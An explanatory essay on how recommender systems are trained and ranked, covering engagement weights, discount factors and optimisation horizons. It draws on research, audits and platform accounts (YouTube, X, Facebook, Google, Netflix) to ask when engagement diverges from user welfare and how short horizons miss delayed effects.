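# Short-term engagement, long-term optimization and user welfare in recommender systems

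## How a recommender is trained and what its horizon is

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as videos in a feed, posts in a timeline, songs in a playlist or products on a shop's front page. On large platforms, most of these systems learn from engagement, which is recorded user behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, shares and return visits. How such a system affects its users depends a good deal on how far ahead its training takes the consequences of a recommendation into account.

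Recommenders have very large audiences. According to Bekavac and Mayer's *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), the European Union's Digital Services Act puts platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU in a separate "very large" class, and names recommender design as a factor in the risks they must assess. In a 2025 survey of over 6,000 people in six countries, cited in Ammon News' *Amusing or addictive?* (2026), only one in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations if they could.

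### One request to a video feed

A video platform's library holds far too many videos for a large model to score them all while a user waits for the app to load, so the recommender works in stages. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) list four in *Learned Ranking Function*, a paper about YouTube's recommender. Candidate generation cuts the library down to a short list of videos that might suit the user. A multitask model, which has several outputs, then predicts how the user would respond to each candidate, such as the chance of a click and the watch time after it. The ranking stage combines those predictions into one score per video and sorts by it. Re-ranking adjusts the sorted list to account for how videos affect one another, for instance to keep it varied.

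According to *SWIM* (Pu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper written largely at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, retrieval typically leaves thousands of videos, ranking leaves hundreds, and re-ranking picks the list that the user sees. X, formerly Twitter, works on a similar scale. In the 2025 code that Bekavac and Mayer audited, it gathers about 1,700 candidate posts per request and predicts 15 kinds of engagement for each.

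The user then watches, skips, likes or leaves. The platform records what it showed and what the user did, and this log becomes training data. YouTube's ranking system trains continuously on records from the past few days, so what it shows on Monday can affect the model that ranks videos on Thursday. The log contains no responses to videos the system never showed.

### Three videos and two weights

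The score is simple to calculate by hand from the predictions. Suppose three candidates remain, and for each one the model predicts the expected minutes of watching (counting zero if the user scrolls past) and the probability of a like. The platform gives a minute a weight of 1 and a like a weight of 4.

| Video | Expected minutes | Chance of a like | Score if a like weighs 4 | Score if a like weighs 12 |
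|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank clip | 3.0 | 0.05 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| News summary | 2.5 | 0.10 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Guitar lesson | 2.0 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 4.4 |

The prank clip scores 1 × 3.0 + 4 × 0.05 = 3.2 and ranks first, while the guitar lesson ranks last. Raising the weight of a like to 12 reverses the order, even though the predictions and the user are the same.

In general, if the model makes k predictions s₁ to s_k about an item, its score is

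score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_k s_k

where the w's are the weights. Wu and colleagues give this weighted sum as an example of the hand-designed formulas that Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou have used. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, draw a useful line through the middle of it. Predicting how a user will react is a forecasting task, and a forecast can be right or wrong. Setting what each reaction is worth is a judgment by the platform, and no amount of data on clicks will show that 4 was the correct weight and 12 a mistake.

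Outsiders seldom see these weights. Twitter published its formula in 2023, a step that the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes as a first for a major social media platform. A predicted reply then had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5. Li and Gao note that X had cut the reply to 5 in its published weights of August 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, lists other weights from that month as about 20 for sharing a post by copying its link, 4 for a follow, and still 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Mick, a user who reads each release of the code, puts a like at 0.708 in the latest one in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, and a predicted "not interested" at −55.72, down from −43.2 in August.

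JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned walk through the August code, explains that each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one particular viewer will act. The sum does not include a count of past likes, so the weights do not mean that one copied link brings a post as much reach as forty likes. Rare actions also need large weights to have much effect on the score. If the model gives a post a 5% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a copied link, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the link adds 0.02.

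Engineers can pick the weights by hand or use automatic searches, described by Wu and colleagues, that tune them to improve the ranking. Someone still has to choose the metric the search uses to compare settings.

### Learning from the log

The predictions usually come from supervised learning, which means learning from examples with known answers. Each line of the log is one example. It might record the user, the video and the time of day, along with the answer that she watched for 40 seconds and did not tap "like". Over a very large number of lines, training compares the model's prediction with the answer and adjusts the model's parameters to shrink the error. The error measure does not favour clicks, since correctly predicting that a user won't click counts as much as correctly predicting that she will. The push towards engagement comes afterwards, when the ranking stage sorts videos by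 the score.

Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* that practical recommenders were largely "myopic", meaning that they estimated the user's immediate response to a recommendation but not its effect on what the user did later. YouTube and other platforms have since deployed systems that optimize for longer-run results, but these systems still build on predictions of immediate responses.

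### Objective, policy and discount factor

The objective, or reward, is the number that training makes as large as possible. A policy is the rule the system uses to pick its next recommendation, such as "sort by expected minutes plus four times the chance of a like." The horizon is how far ahead the objective counts the consequences of a recommendation.

Let r₀ be the reward from the present recommendation, for instance the minutes watched, and let r₁, r₂ and so on be the rewards at the steps after it. A long-horizon objective adds these up, usually with a discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight of each further step into the future:

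G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

When γ = 0, every term after the first vanishes, which leaves G = r₀. That objective is fully myopic, because nothing the recommendation does to the user afterwards changes its value. Wu and colleagues write the sum as the immediate reward plus γ times the expected reward from everything that follows, which makes it easy to see that γ = 0 removes all future reward.

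Suppose that recommending video A leads a user to watch for 5 minutes now and 1 minute at each of the next two steps, while recommending video B leads her to watch for 3 minutes at all three steps. With a discount factor γ of 0, A scores higher, by 5 to 3. With γ = 0.5, A still scores higher, by 5.75 to 5.25. With γ = 0.9, B scores higher, by 8.13 to 6.71. Changing γ alone reverses the ranking, at a value of about 0.62.

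The time span a given γ covers depends on the length of a step. If every step gave the same reward r₀ forever, the discounted sum would be r₀/(1 − γ), which is worth ten steps of reward when γ = 0.9 and a hundred when γ = 0.99. A hundred steps is more than three months if a step is a day, but may be a single evening if a step is one short video. Ie and colleagues frame their problem around the session, which is one continuous visit. A recommender can be long-horizon in the technical sense even if its objective ends with the session.

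In *SWIM*, Pu and colleagues also take the session as the unit, but they set the horizon by weighting each later reward by the probability that the user is still in the session. If that probability shrank by the same factor at every step, the result would be the discounted sum above, with γ as the probability of continuing at each step. In their model, the probability of continuing depends on the videos the user has already seen. A list of videos can therefore score well because each video is rewarding or because the early ones make the user less likely to leave, and the total combines both effects.

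### Trial, reward and the A/B test

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and reward, usually for reward summed over time. The system shows something, then records the reward and what came next. From many such sequences it estimates how much discounted reward tends to follow each choice, shifts the policy towards the choices with higher estimates, and collects new sequences under the changed policy. It also has to try some videos that do not look best, because otherwise it never learns their value; YouTube's system moves a random candidate to the top with a small probability. RL does not by itself bring a long horizon, since with γ = 0 it learns only from immediate responses. Supervised learning can have a fairly long horizon if engineers train a model to predict whether a user will come back next week. Ie and colleagues remark that very long horizons, such as a user's "lifetime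 value", are often problematic for any RL method. Someone who quits in June may have seen thousands of recommendations since January, and it is hard to tell from the log which ones mattered.

However a recommender is trained, platforms commonly decide whether to adopt a change by running a randomized A/B test. The platform randomly assigns users to two groups, then gives one group the new version and leaves the other on the old one. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so if their outcomes differ by more than chance would produce, the change caused the difference. X's code supports such tests. Bekavac and Mayer found that its settings take their live values while the system runs and can differ between experiment groups. A test can also measure outcomes that weren't used in training. For example, a company might train its model on clicks but reject any version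 that lowers retention (whether, or how often, users come back). A test cannot measure anything that happens after it ends.

### Three horizons in one company

"Long-term" can refer to the horizon of the training objective, of the test used to approve a change, or of the company's business goal. Discussions of recommender systems often fail to distinguish them.

A platform's ranking model might be trained to predict clicks and watch time, an objective that covers only the seconds or minutes a user spends on each video. The company might test each change to the model for a week or two, while its business goal is to have loyal subscribers, or an audience that advertisers will pay for, in five years. An executive who says the company optimizes for the long term may be sincere, but that goal does not lengthen the model's training horizon.

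A system's metric, training data and tests can cover different lengths of time, even when the system is built for long-run results. *Learned Ranking Function* describes a YouTube system whose main metric is long-term cumulative user satisfaction. The system trains on data from the past few days, and its A/B tests ran for about a week. The metric may well be a good proxy for results over a year, but a week of testing cannot check that assumption directly.

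The horizons also affect one another. If engineers tune the weights of a myopic ranking formula until return visits go up in tests, the formula still uses only immediate reactions, but its weights now partly reflect whether users come back. Working out what a recommender optimizes therefore requires looking at the tuning and launch decisions as well as the model's objective.

A short horizon ignores later effects on the user. If prank clips bore the guitar learner with the whole app within a month, or leave her worse off in some way that no click records, a myopic objective doesn't count the effect. A longer horizon includes her behaviour over that month in the score, but recommendations can alter that behaviour. The system can then score higher by serving the interests she already has, which seems to be what everyone hopes for, or by turning her into someone who watches more. Engagement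 is an imperfect guide to user welfare, meaning how well off the user is, so a larger total does not show which of these has happened. The central question in this subject is whether a platform can make its recommender count later effects on users without also rewarding it for changing what they want.

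## When engagement is a poor measure of user welfare

To judge whether higher engagement has left a user better off, we need a standard of welfare other than engagement. Suppose the guitar learner opens her video app at 11 p.m., intending to stay for ten minutes, and puts the phone down at 3 a.m. The next morning she wishes she had gone to bed earlier. The platform logs four hours of viewing, and an objective that counts minutes gives that night one of her highest scores.

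### Three standards of welfare

Suppose a woman stays up late watching videos on an app and later regrets the lost sleep. Economists call preferences "revealed" when they infer them from behaviour, and *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) describes ranking by engagement as optimizing for these preferences. By this standard the night went well, because she could have closed the app at any moment and kept watching. Her regret may be no more than a wish to have had both the videos and the sleep. But if she had also installed a blocker that shuts the app at midnight, and switched it off that night, her choices conflict, and we can't tell from her behaviour alone which choice shows what is good for her.

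Another way is to ask what she would want on reflection. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) treats what people say they want, their stated preferences, as a proxy for what they would choose after careful thought. By this measure the night was a failure, because she says it was. But people also say they want things they never take up. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) recounts how one of its authors ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. Recommending more four-hour epics would probably not have made that customer better off.

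The remaining standard is how well her life goes, including her sleep, health, mood, work and friendships. Judgments by this standard can differ from those by the other two. If she had the next day off and one of the videos finally taught her a difficult chord, the night may have been good for her even though she regretted it. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, gives an opposite example in *On YouTube’s recommendation system* (2021). A viewer may report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but the company still does not want to recommend them. The difficulty with this standard is that someone has to decide what a good life contains, and that person may not be the user.

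These problems come from what the platform measures, so they would remain at any horizon. An objective that adds up minutes with γ = 0.99 counts the sleepless night as a gain, along with every similar night in the months that follow. A longer horizon helps only if the harm eventually changes her behaviour, for instance if she gets so fed up that she deletes the app. If she regrets her nights for years but keeps coming back, the log contains no change in behaviour that a longer horizon could capture.

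### An impulsive self and a reflective self

A party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away, so the host can't tell from the eating alone whether to refill it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, builds a mathematical model of media use on this example. The model assumes that the platform wants only to make its users happy but can see only what they do, so none of the problems in the model come from the platform's greed.

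The user in the model has two selves, system 1 and system 2. System 2 is reflective and looks ahead, and its preferences count as the user's real ones. It gets an average value v from each item. Staying for an item means giving up W, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing. After each item, there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more. Otherwise, further items are worth nothing to it.

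System 1 is impulsive and reacts faster. An item appeals to it with probability p, called the "moreishness" of the content. When an item does, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave.

A session then has two phases. While system 2 still wants more, the user gains v − W per item, for 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once system 2 has had enough, the user stays on only as long as system 1 keeps reaching for the next item. That lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W. Adding the phases gives

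welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Moreishness lengthens the session and lowers welfare. System 2 also decides whether to open the app. If it expects total welfare from the session to be negative, it doesn't open the app, and the session length is zero.

For example, let v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, and suppose the platform can vary only the moreishness of its content.

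| Moreishness p | Average session (items) | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 11 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 13 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

As a platform moves down this table, engagement rises by half and then drops to zero. Kleinberg and his co-authors compare the last step to going "cold turkey" and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users. They prove that when only p varies, the content that maximizes engagement always gives the user zero welfare.

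Better content could also have produced the 15-item session. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.9 to about 0.933 because the videos hold system 2's interest for longer, the average session is again 15 items, but welfare is 7.5. An A/B test that compares session lengths cannot distinguish this improvement from the change that left the user with zero welfare.

Moreish content isn't always bad for people in the model, since videos that are hard to put down are often more enjoyable too. If v rises by 0.1 for every 0.1 rise in p and the other numbers stay the same, welfare grows with moreishness until p is about 0.68, where the average session is 12 items. Welfare then falls, reaching zero at a p of about 0.93, where the average session is 24 items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to welfare only until p reaches about 0.68, and session length alone does not show when welfare starts to fall.

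Engagement can also be misleading when users aren't acting on impulse. Someone who wants to pair earphones with a phone is best served by one clear video. A series of poor videos would keep them watching longer, but each would be worth less to them. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever the most engaging content differs from the best content for the user, it must either be more moreish, meaning that it tempts the user to keep going, or hold the user for longer at a lower value per item. If no content is very moreish and all of it is worth about the same, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

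### Temptation and what the user would otherwise do

Anwar and colleagues look at which item a user picks, where Kleinberg and his co-authors look at how long she stays. Each option has an "enrichment", the value she gets from it, and a "temptation", its immediate pull. She takes the option with the highest value of

λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how much enrichment counts when she chooses. One option always lies outside the platform. In the example below, that option is going to bed, and λ is 0.25.

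| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar lesson | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Prank clip | 2 | 6 | 5.0 |
| Going to bed | 6 | 1 | 2.25 |

If the app recommends only the lesson, she watches it and gets 8. If it also recommends the prank clip, she watches the clip and gets 2, less than she would have got from going to bed. An extra recommendation can therefore do any amount of harm if the item is tempting enough, whereas in standard models of choice it does little harm because the user can ignore it.

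Recommending only the most enriching items doesn't always serve users best. If a user's alternative is online gambling, he will probably keep gambling when offered a dry lecture, but he might watch a lively popular-science show instead. In one simulation, a platform's items were on average more enriching and less tempting than the alternatives. Recommending by clicks, or even by temptation alone, was better for users than recommending by ratings or enrichment, because it kept them away from something worse. When the alternative was better than anything on the platform, as for a student who ought to be revising for an exam, tempting recommendations harmed users.

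The paper's algorithm weighs an item's enrichment against the chance that the user will turn it down for something else. It beat every other algorithm tested in these simulations. However, the simulated users followed the same choice rule that the algorithm assumes, so the result shows that the method works if real users choose this way. A further test used real film ratings from MovieLens, but the site has no record of which films people saw on offer and passed over, so this test also relied on simulated choices.

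### Asking users about their own feeds

The most careful test of whether real feeds depart from what users want comes from Twitter. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from. One question was whether they wanted to see tweets like the one shown.

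Across all tweets, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection to the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much ratings vary around their average). For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 SD. The algorithm's selection contained more anger, by 0.47 SD for all tweets and 0.75 SD for political ones, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24 SD. Users also felt worse about the other side after reading it.

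Overall, engagement ranking did slightly better than no ranking at showing people tweets they wanted, so these numbers don't support the claim that it ignores what people want. But the link between engagement and what people want is weak. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, yet in these results people wanted its tweets barely more than those in the unranked feed, and they wanted its political tweets less.

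The researchers also built a third feed for each user, from the ten tweets the user said she wanted most. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Giving people what they want on reflection may therefore harm public debate in ways that any one user's welfare does not reflect. The researchers chose each feed from only about twenty tweets, so a platform choosing from millions might do better.

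*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) audits X's feed by comparing it with users' values instead of their opinions of single posts. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American X users in the autumn of 2024. A language model labelled the values each post expressed, such as caring, tradition or security, and the researchers compared these with the values the users professed. Posts from the accounts users followed matched their own values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the ranking promoted among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own.

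Replies may explain part of this. People tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values, but this pattern was much weaker for replies, and Democrats' replies leaned slightly towards posts that clashed with their values. People often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X's published weight for a predicted reply is far higher than for a like. Epstein and colleagues present this mechanism as a conjecture that still needs a causal test. A correlation with people's values also doesn't show that a feed serves their welfare, since someone who values caring may not want a feed full of posts about it.

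Kim and colleagues measured both kinds of preference in the same young adults, aged 19 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much they wanted similar posts in an ideal feed. They gave most of their coins to posts from reliable sources, but did not favor those sources in their reactions.

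This study is much weaker evidence that such gaps are common. Its final sample was 20 people, and the researchers had excluded anyone who showed no gap because they wanted to interview people about their gaps. One interviewee described liking a single conspiracy post, without meaning to ask for more, and then getting many more.

### Phone use and self-control

People can easily state a preference, so it helps to know whether they will act on it or even pay for it. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) revisit an experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. An app on the participants' phones recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

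The researchers offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group, which suggests that use is habit-forming and that using less now makes it easier to use less later.

Other participants got a tool for setting their own daily limits, with no reward for using it. About 89% used the tool, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 to keep it for three more weeks. People who already watch only as much as they want have no reason to pay for a tool that limits them.

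The researchers use these responses and an economic model of habit and self-control to estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day on average. The estimate was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

The effects on well-being were far smaller. An overall index of well-being rose by 0.09 SD in the group that received payments and by 0.04 SD in the group with limits, and the 0.04 SD rise could be due to chance. Most of the gain came from better concentration, and neither group showed a clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. Engagement therefore diverged widely from what people wanted on reflection but only modestly from their well-being, at least over a few weeks.

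None of this evidence isolates the effect of the recommender. The 31% estimate covers messaging friends, notifications and ordinary web browsing as well as ranked feeds. The experiment also predates much of the growth of short-video feeds, and its participants were volunteers who had answered a Facebook advertisement. Reweighting the sample to match the national population raised the estimate.

The earlier write-up, *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), reports that participants were partly unaware of their own self-control problems. In the two-selves model, system 2 foresees how long system 1 will keep the user on the app, and stays away when the visit isn't worth it. A real user who underestimates that time would keep making visits that leave them worse off, so quitting is a less reliable warning sign than the model implies.

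### YouTube's move from clicks to surveys

Platforms have long known that their measures go wrong, and YouTube has repeatedly changed its own to correct them. In 2008, by YouTube's account, the system ranked videos by popularity and gave everyone the same "Trending" page. Personalized recommendations later relied on clicks. By 2011 the company had noticed that a click does not mean the viewer wanted the video. Goodrow gives the example of a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match, who clicks on several promising thumbnails and gets people in their bedrooms talking about the match. A system that relies on clicks counts each of those clicks as a success, even though the fan hasn't found the highlights.

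In 2012 YouTube added watch time to its recommendation system. Views immediately fell by 20%, but the company accepted the loss because it thought watch time was a better sign of value. Watch time is also a flawed measure. Goodrow describes spending nights on random videos when a language lesson or a cooking tutorial would have been a better use of the time. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives four or five. Few people fill in the surveys, so YouTube trains a model on the responses to predict how everyone else would have answered, and tests it on responses held out of training.

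YouTube's help pages now list two goals for the system: helping viewers find videos they want to watch and maximizing their long-term satisfaction. Beaupré, a YouTube director, told PPC Land that the company does not want to assume all viewing time is valuable, since a viewer may sit through a video waiting for a payoff that never comes. Beaupré thinks no single metric is a good indicator of value. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements how heavily today's ranking weighs survey predictions against watch time.

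### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook made its best-known fix to News Feed in January 2018. According to Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, the aim was for people to connect more with each other and consume less media in isolation. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told investors that the time people spent on Facebook would become more valuable, and Fortune (2018) reports that he expected the amount of time to fall. Metz, who saw internal documents for CNN Business, reports that Facebook also wanted to quickly reverse a decline in commenting, liking and resharing that it saw in late 2017.

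The new metric, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, gave points for different kinds of response. According to leaked documents summarized in *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a like earned 1 point, a reshare 5 and a written comment 15 to 30, depending on its length. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that reaction emojis, including the angry face, counted five times as much as a like, because Facebook took them as a sign that a post had made a stronger emotional impression. By September 2020, Facebook had cut the emojis' value to between 0 and 2 points.

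Under such weights, a long argument in the comments counts as much as many likes. In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral while posts about self-care and animals had trouble spreading. His example, a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, and many of the commenters were attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021).

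A publisher's complaint is one interested party's view of a few posts. Nieman Lab also cites a 2019 report which found that articles on abortion, religion and guns had gained ground and that anger dominated the reactions on many pages. These findings are suggestive, but they don't separate the effect of the weights from other causes of division among Americans at the time. The Fox Business headline *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* indicates that Facebook used that point in its defence.

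Even if the weights did only part of what critics allege, the episode shows a problem with using behaviour to measure welfare. Facebook was prepared to lose viewing time for something it considered better for people, but it measured this by counting comments, which people also leave on posts they hate.

### The case for trusting behaviour

Defenders of engagement as a measure start with the weaknesses of asking users what they want. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that economists have usually trusted what people do more than what they say, because stated preferences may fail to predict behaviour and respondents tend to give the answer they think the researcher wants. A young adult who gives her coins to reliable news outlets may be showing how she would like to be seen. Behavioural data is also far more plentiful than survey data.

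Engagement and quality don't always conflict. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months.

Another objection is paternalism. Treating a user's reflective preferences as her real ones is the theorist's decision, and it isn't obvious why her plans for the week should always override her wish to watch a prank video at midnight. A platform that hides the video because of its estimated "enrichment" for her is substituting its judgment for hers. This objection is strong against a company that makes such decisions on its own, but much weaker against the limits in the phone experiment, which participants chose themselves and were willing to pay for.

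People can also use a product more than they would like and still be much better off for having it. Allcott and colleagues estimate, under simplifying assumptions, that self-control problems with social media cost users in the United States about $20 billion a year. They compare this with estimates that a single large platform provides between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

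Personalization brings measurable benefits. In a large field experiment that Donnelly and colleagues ran on the shopping site Wayfair, personalized rankings gave shoppers substantially more consumer surplus than a uniform list of bestsellers, though some gained far more than others (as summarized in Uğurel and Yabe, 2026, *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*). Shopping is a favourable case for treating choices as evidence of welfare, since people usually think longer about buying a sofa than about watching the next clip.

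The closest equivalent for video comes from Netflix. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2026), Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues fitted a model of viewing choices to the records of two million American users and used it to estimate the effect of simpler recommenders. Replacing the current system with matrix factorization, a method Netflix used about ten years earlier, would lower engagement by 4%. Recommending whatever is most popular would lower it by 12%, and recommending at random by 16%. These results are simulated, but the model's estimates of how viewers switch between titles agreed well with a separate randomized experiment.

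Most of the effect of recommendations came from matching titles to the right viewers, and much less came from simply displaying them. This counts in favour of the system, since a recommender that only pushed whatever it displayed would show the opposite pattern. According to the paper, higher retention should reflect some gain in welfare, but it makes no precise claims about the value to users because different reasons for watching more would have different implications for welfare. Engagement rises both when the system matches a viewer with a series she loves and when a viewer cannot stop at the end of an episode.

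## Delayed effects that a short horizon leaves out

A myopic objective omits a recommendation's delayed effects, which are changes in whether a user comes back, how she behaves when she does, or what state she is in by then. She may delete the app after one bad evening, or learn to ignore advertisements after a month of irrelevant ones. She may also return a little less satisfied than before.

A system that counts only today's viewing minutes leaves out tomorrow's. This timing problem would remain even if minutes measured welfare perfectly. The guitar learner's sleepless night was a different problem, because the platform counted the wrong thing.

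### A two-item example

Suppose a platform shows each user one item a day and has two to choose from. Item A gets 10 minutes of viewing and leaves an 80% chance that the user returns the next day. Item B gets 8 minutes and leaves a 90% chance. A user who leaves never comes back. A myopic system, which counts only today's viewing, picks A.

If the platform always shows A, a user stays for 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 days on average and watches for 10/0.2 = 50 minutes in total. If it always shows B, she stays for 10 days on average and watches for 8/0.1 = 80 minutes. The myopic system picks A because it gets more viewing per day, and so loses three-eighths of the total viewing it could have had.

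The table follows the average user who starts on day 1, counting zero minutes once she has left.

| Day | Minutes that day, A | Minutes that day, B | Total so far, A | Total so far, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 24.4 | 21.7 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 36.9 | 37.5 |
| 30 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 49.9 | 76.6 |

An A/B test that added up five days of viewing would still favour A. A test that measured minutes per active user would favour A however long it ran, because the average excludes people who left, and each remaining user watches 10 minutes of A or 8 of B.

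A discount factor leads the system to choose B over A only if it is high enough. With a daily discount factor of γ, A is worth 10/(1 − 0.8γ) and B is worth 8/(1 − 0.9γ), so B is worth more once γ exceeds about 0.77. If the discount is instead applied per video, a γ of 0.99 for someone who watches 120 videos a day compounds to about 0.30 per day, which is below that threshold, so the system would still pick A.

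### Chocolate and Kale

Unlike the platform in this example, a real platform has to learn from its log how each item affects the chance that a user returns. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019) explains why this is hard even for a system with a long horizon. Its model has two kinds of item. "Chocolate" is appealing at once but makes users less engaged over time, while "Kale" is less appealing but makes them more engaged. Both affect engagement through the user's overall satisfaction with the service, which changes slowly and which the system cannot observe.

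In one set of simulations the rules were as follows, where p is a running balance of what the user has been shown:

p becomes 0.9p + 1 after Kale, and 0.9p − 1 after Chocolate

satisfaction s = 1/(1 + e^(−0.25p))

average engagement = 8s for Chocolate, and 2s for Kale

A user whose balance p is zero has a satisfaction of 0.5, so Chocolate earns 4 and Kale earns 1. If the system shows only Chocolate, p drops towards −10, satisfaction falls to 0.08, and each Chocolate earns 0.6. If it shows only Kale, satisfaction rises to 0.92 and each Kale earns 1.8. The best policy shows Kale when satisfaction is low and Chocolate when it is high.

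This policy is hard to learn because a single choice matters so little. One Chocolate too many lowers satisfaction slightly, and the system can make up for it over the next few items. The better item's "advantage", the long-run value lost by choosing the other item just once, is therefore small. The system also has to guess the user's satisfaction from erratic behaviour. When Mladenov and colleagues added noise to that guess and trained the system ten times, its estimates of the two items' values were practically indistinguishable except at the highest levels of satisfaction, and the resulting policies were very poor. Each mistake is small, but on a real service a policy's influence can build up over 10,000 to 100,000 steps.

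The proposed remedy is for the system to pick a kind of item and repeat it for several steps, so that the effects of a bad choice accumulate enough to be distinguished from noise. In the two-item example, showing A once and B from then on yields 10 + 0.8 × 80 = 74 minutes, just 6 fewer than showing B throughout. Showing A for five days before switching to B yields about 60 minutes, and this 20-minute difference is much easier to detect.

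Commitment loses some value because the system can't change course in the meantime. Mladenov and colleagues prove that the loss is at most 2kL/(1 − γ), where k is the number of repeated steps and L is the most that an item's long-run value can change in one step. The loss is smaller when users change more slowly. A more flexible version applies an artificial penalty to each switch, so the system switches only when the gain is large.

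In the simulations, repeating each choice for a few steps nearly doubled performance in the best case. The switching penalty helped less, and setting it too high was worse than having none. The simulated users were designed to change smoothly, but the model does explain how a platform could adopt a long-horizon objective and still learn little about delayed effects.

### Advertisements, notifications and tabloid videos

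Google produced some of the earliest large-scale evidence of delayed effects. An extra ad on a search results page brings in money immediately, but users may learn to ignore ads, which is known as ads blindness. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, measured ads blindness in studies that usually lasted about three months. They tested ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, and under each one users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly.

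*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), the conference paper on the same work, attributes the change to the quality of the advertisements that people had previously seen or clicked. Good advertisements made people more willing to click. Google then cut the number of advertisements in its mobile search by about 50% over two years, although a short test would have supported showing more. The team reports that both users and the business benefited.

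Later experiments suggest that the number of advertisements matters more on some services than on others. A 21-month experiment on the music service Pandora found that listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of advertisements as a month-long test would have suggested. But when Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave Facebook users a browser extension that hid 82% of advertisements, time on the platform rose by only 6%. Replacing targeted advertisements with untargeted ones sharply reduced long-run engagement, which fits Google's finding that advertisement quality matters.

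Facebook's test of notifications is closer to the two-item example, because a notification is a direct attempt to bring the user back today. For more than a year, the company sent one group only the notifications it judged relevant. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that this group at first spent less time on Facebook than the control group, but after a year was spending more. Perhaps people who get fewer pointless alerts pay more attention to the rest. At Instagram, Meta (2022) stopped choosing notifications by how likely people were to click them and instead chose those that would most change what people did. It sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement. In both cases, the company was reporting its own success.

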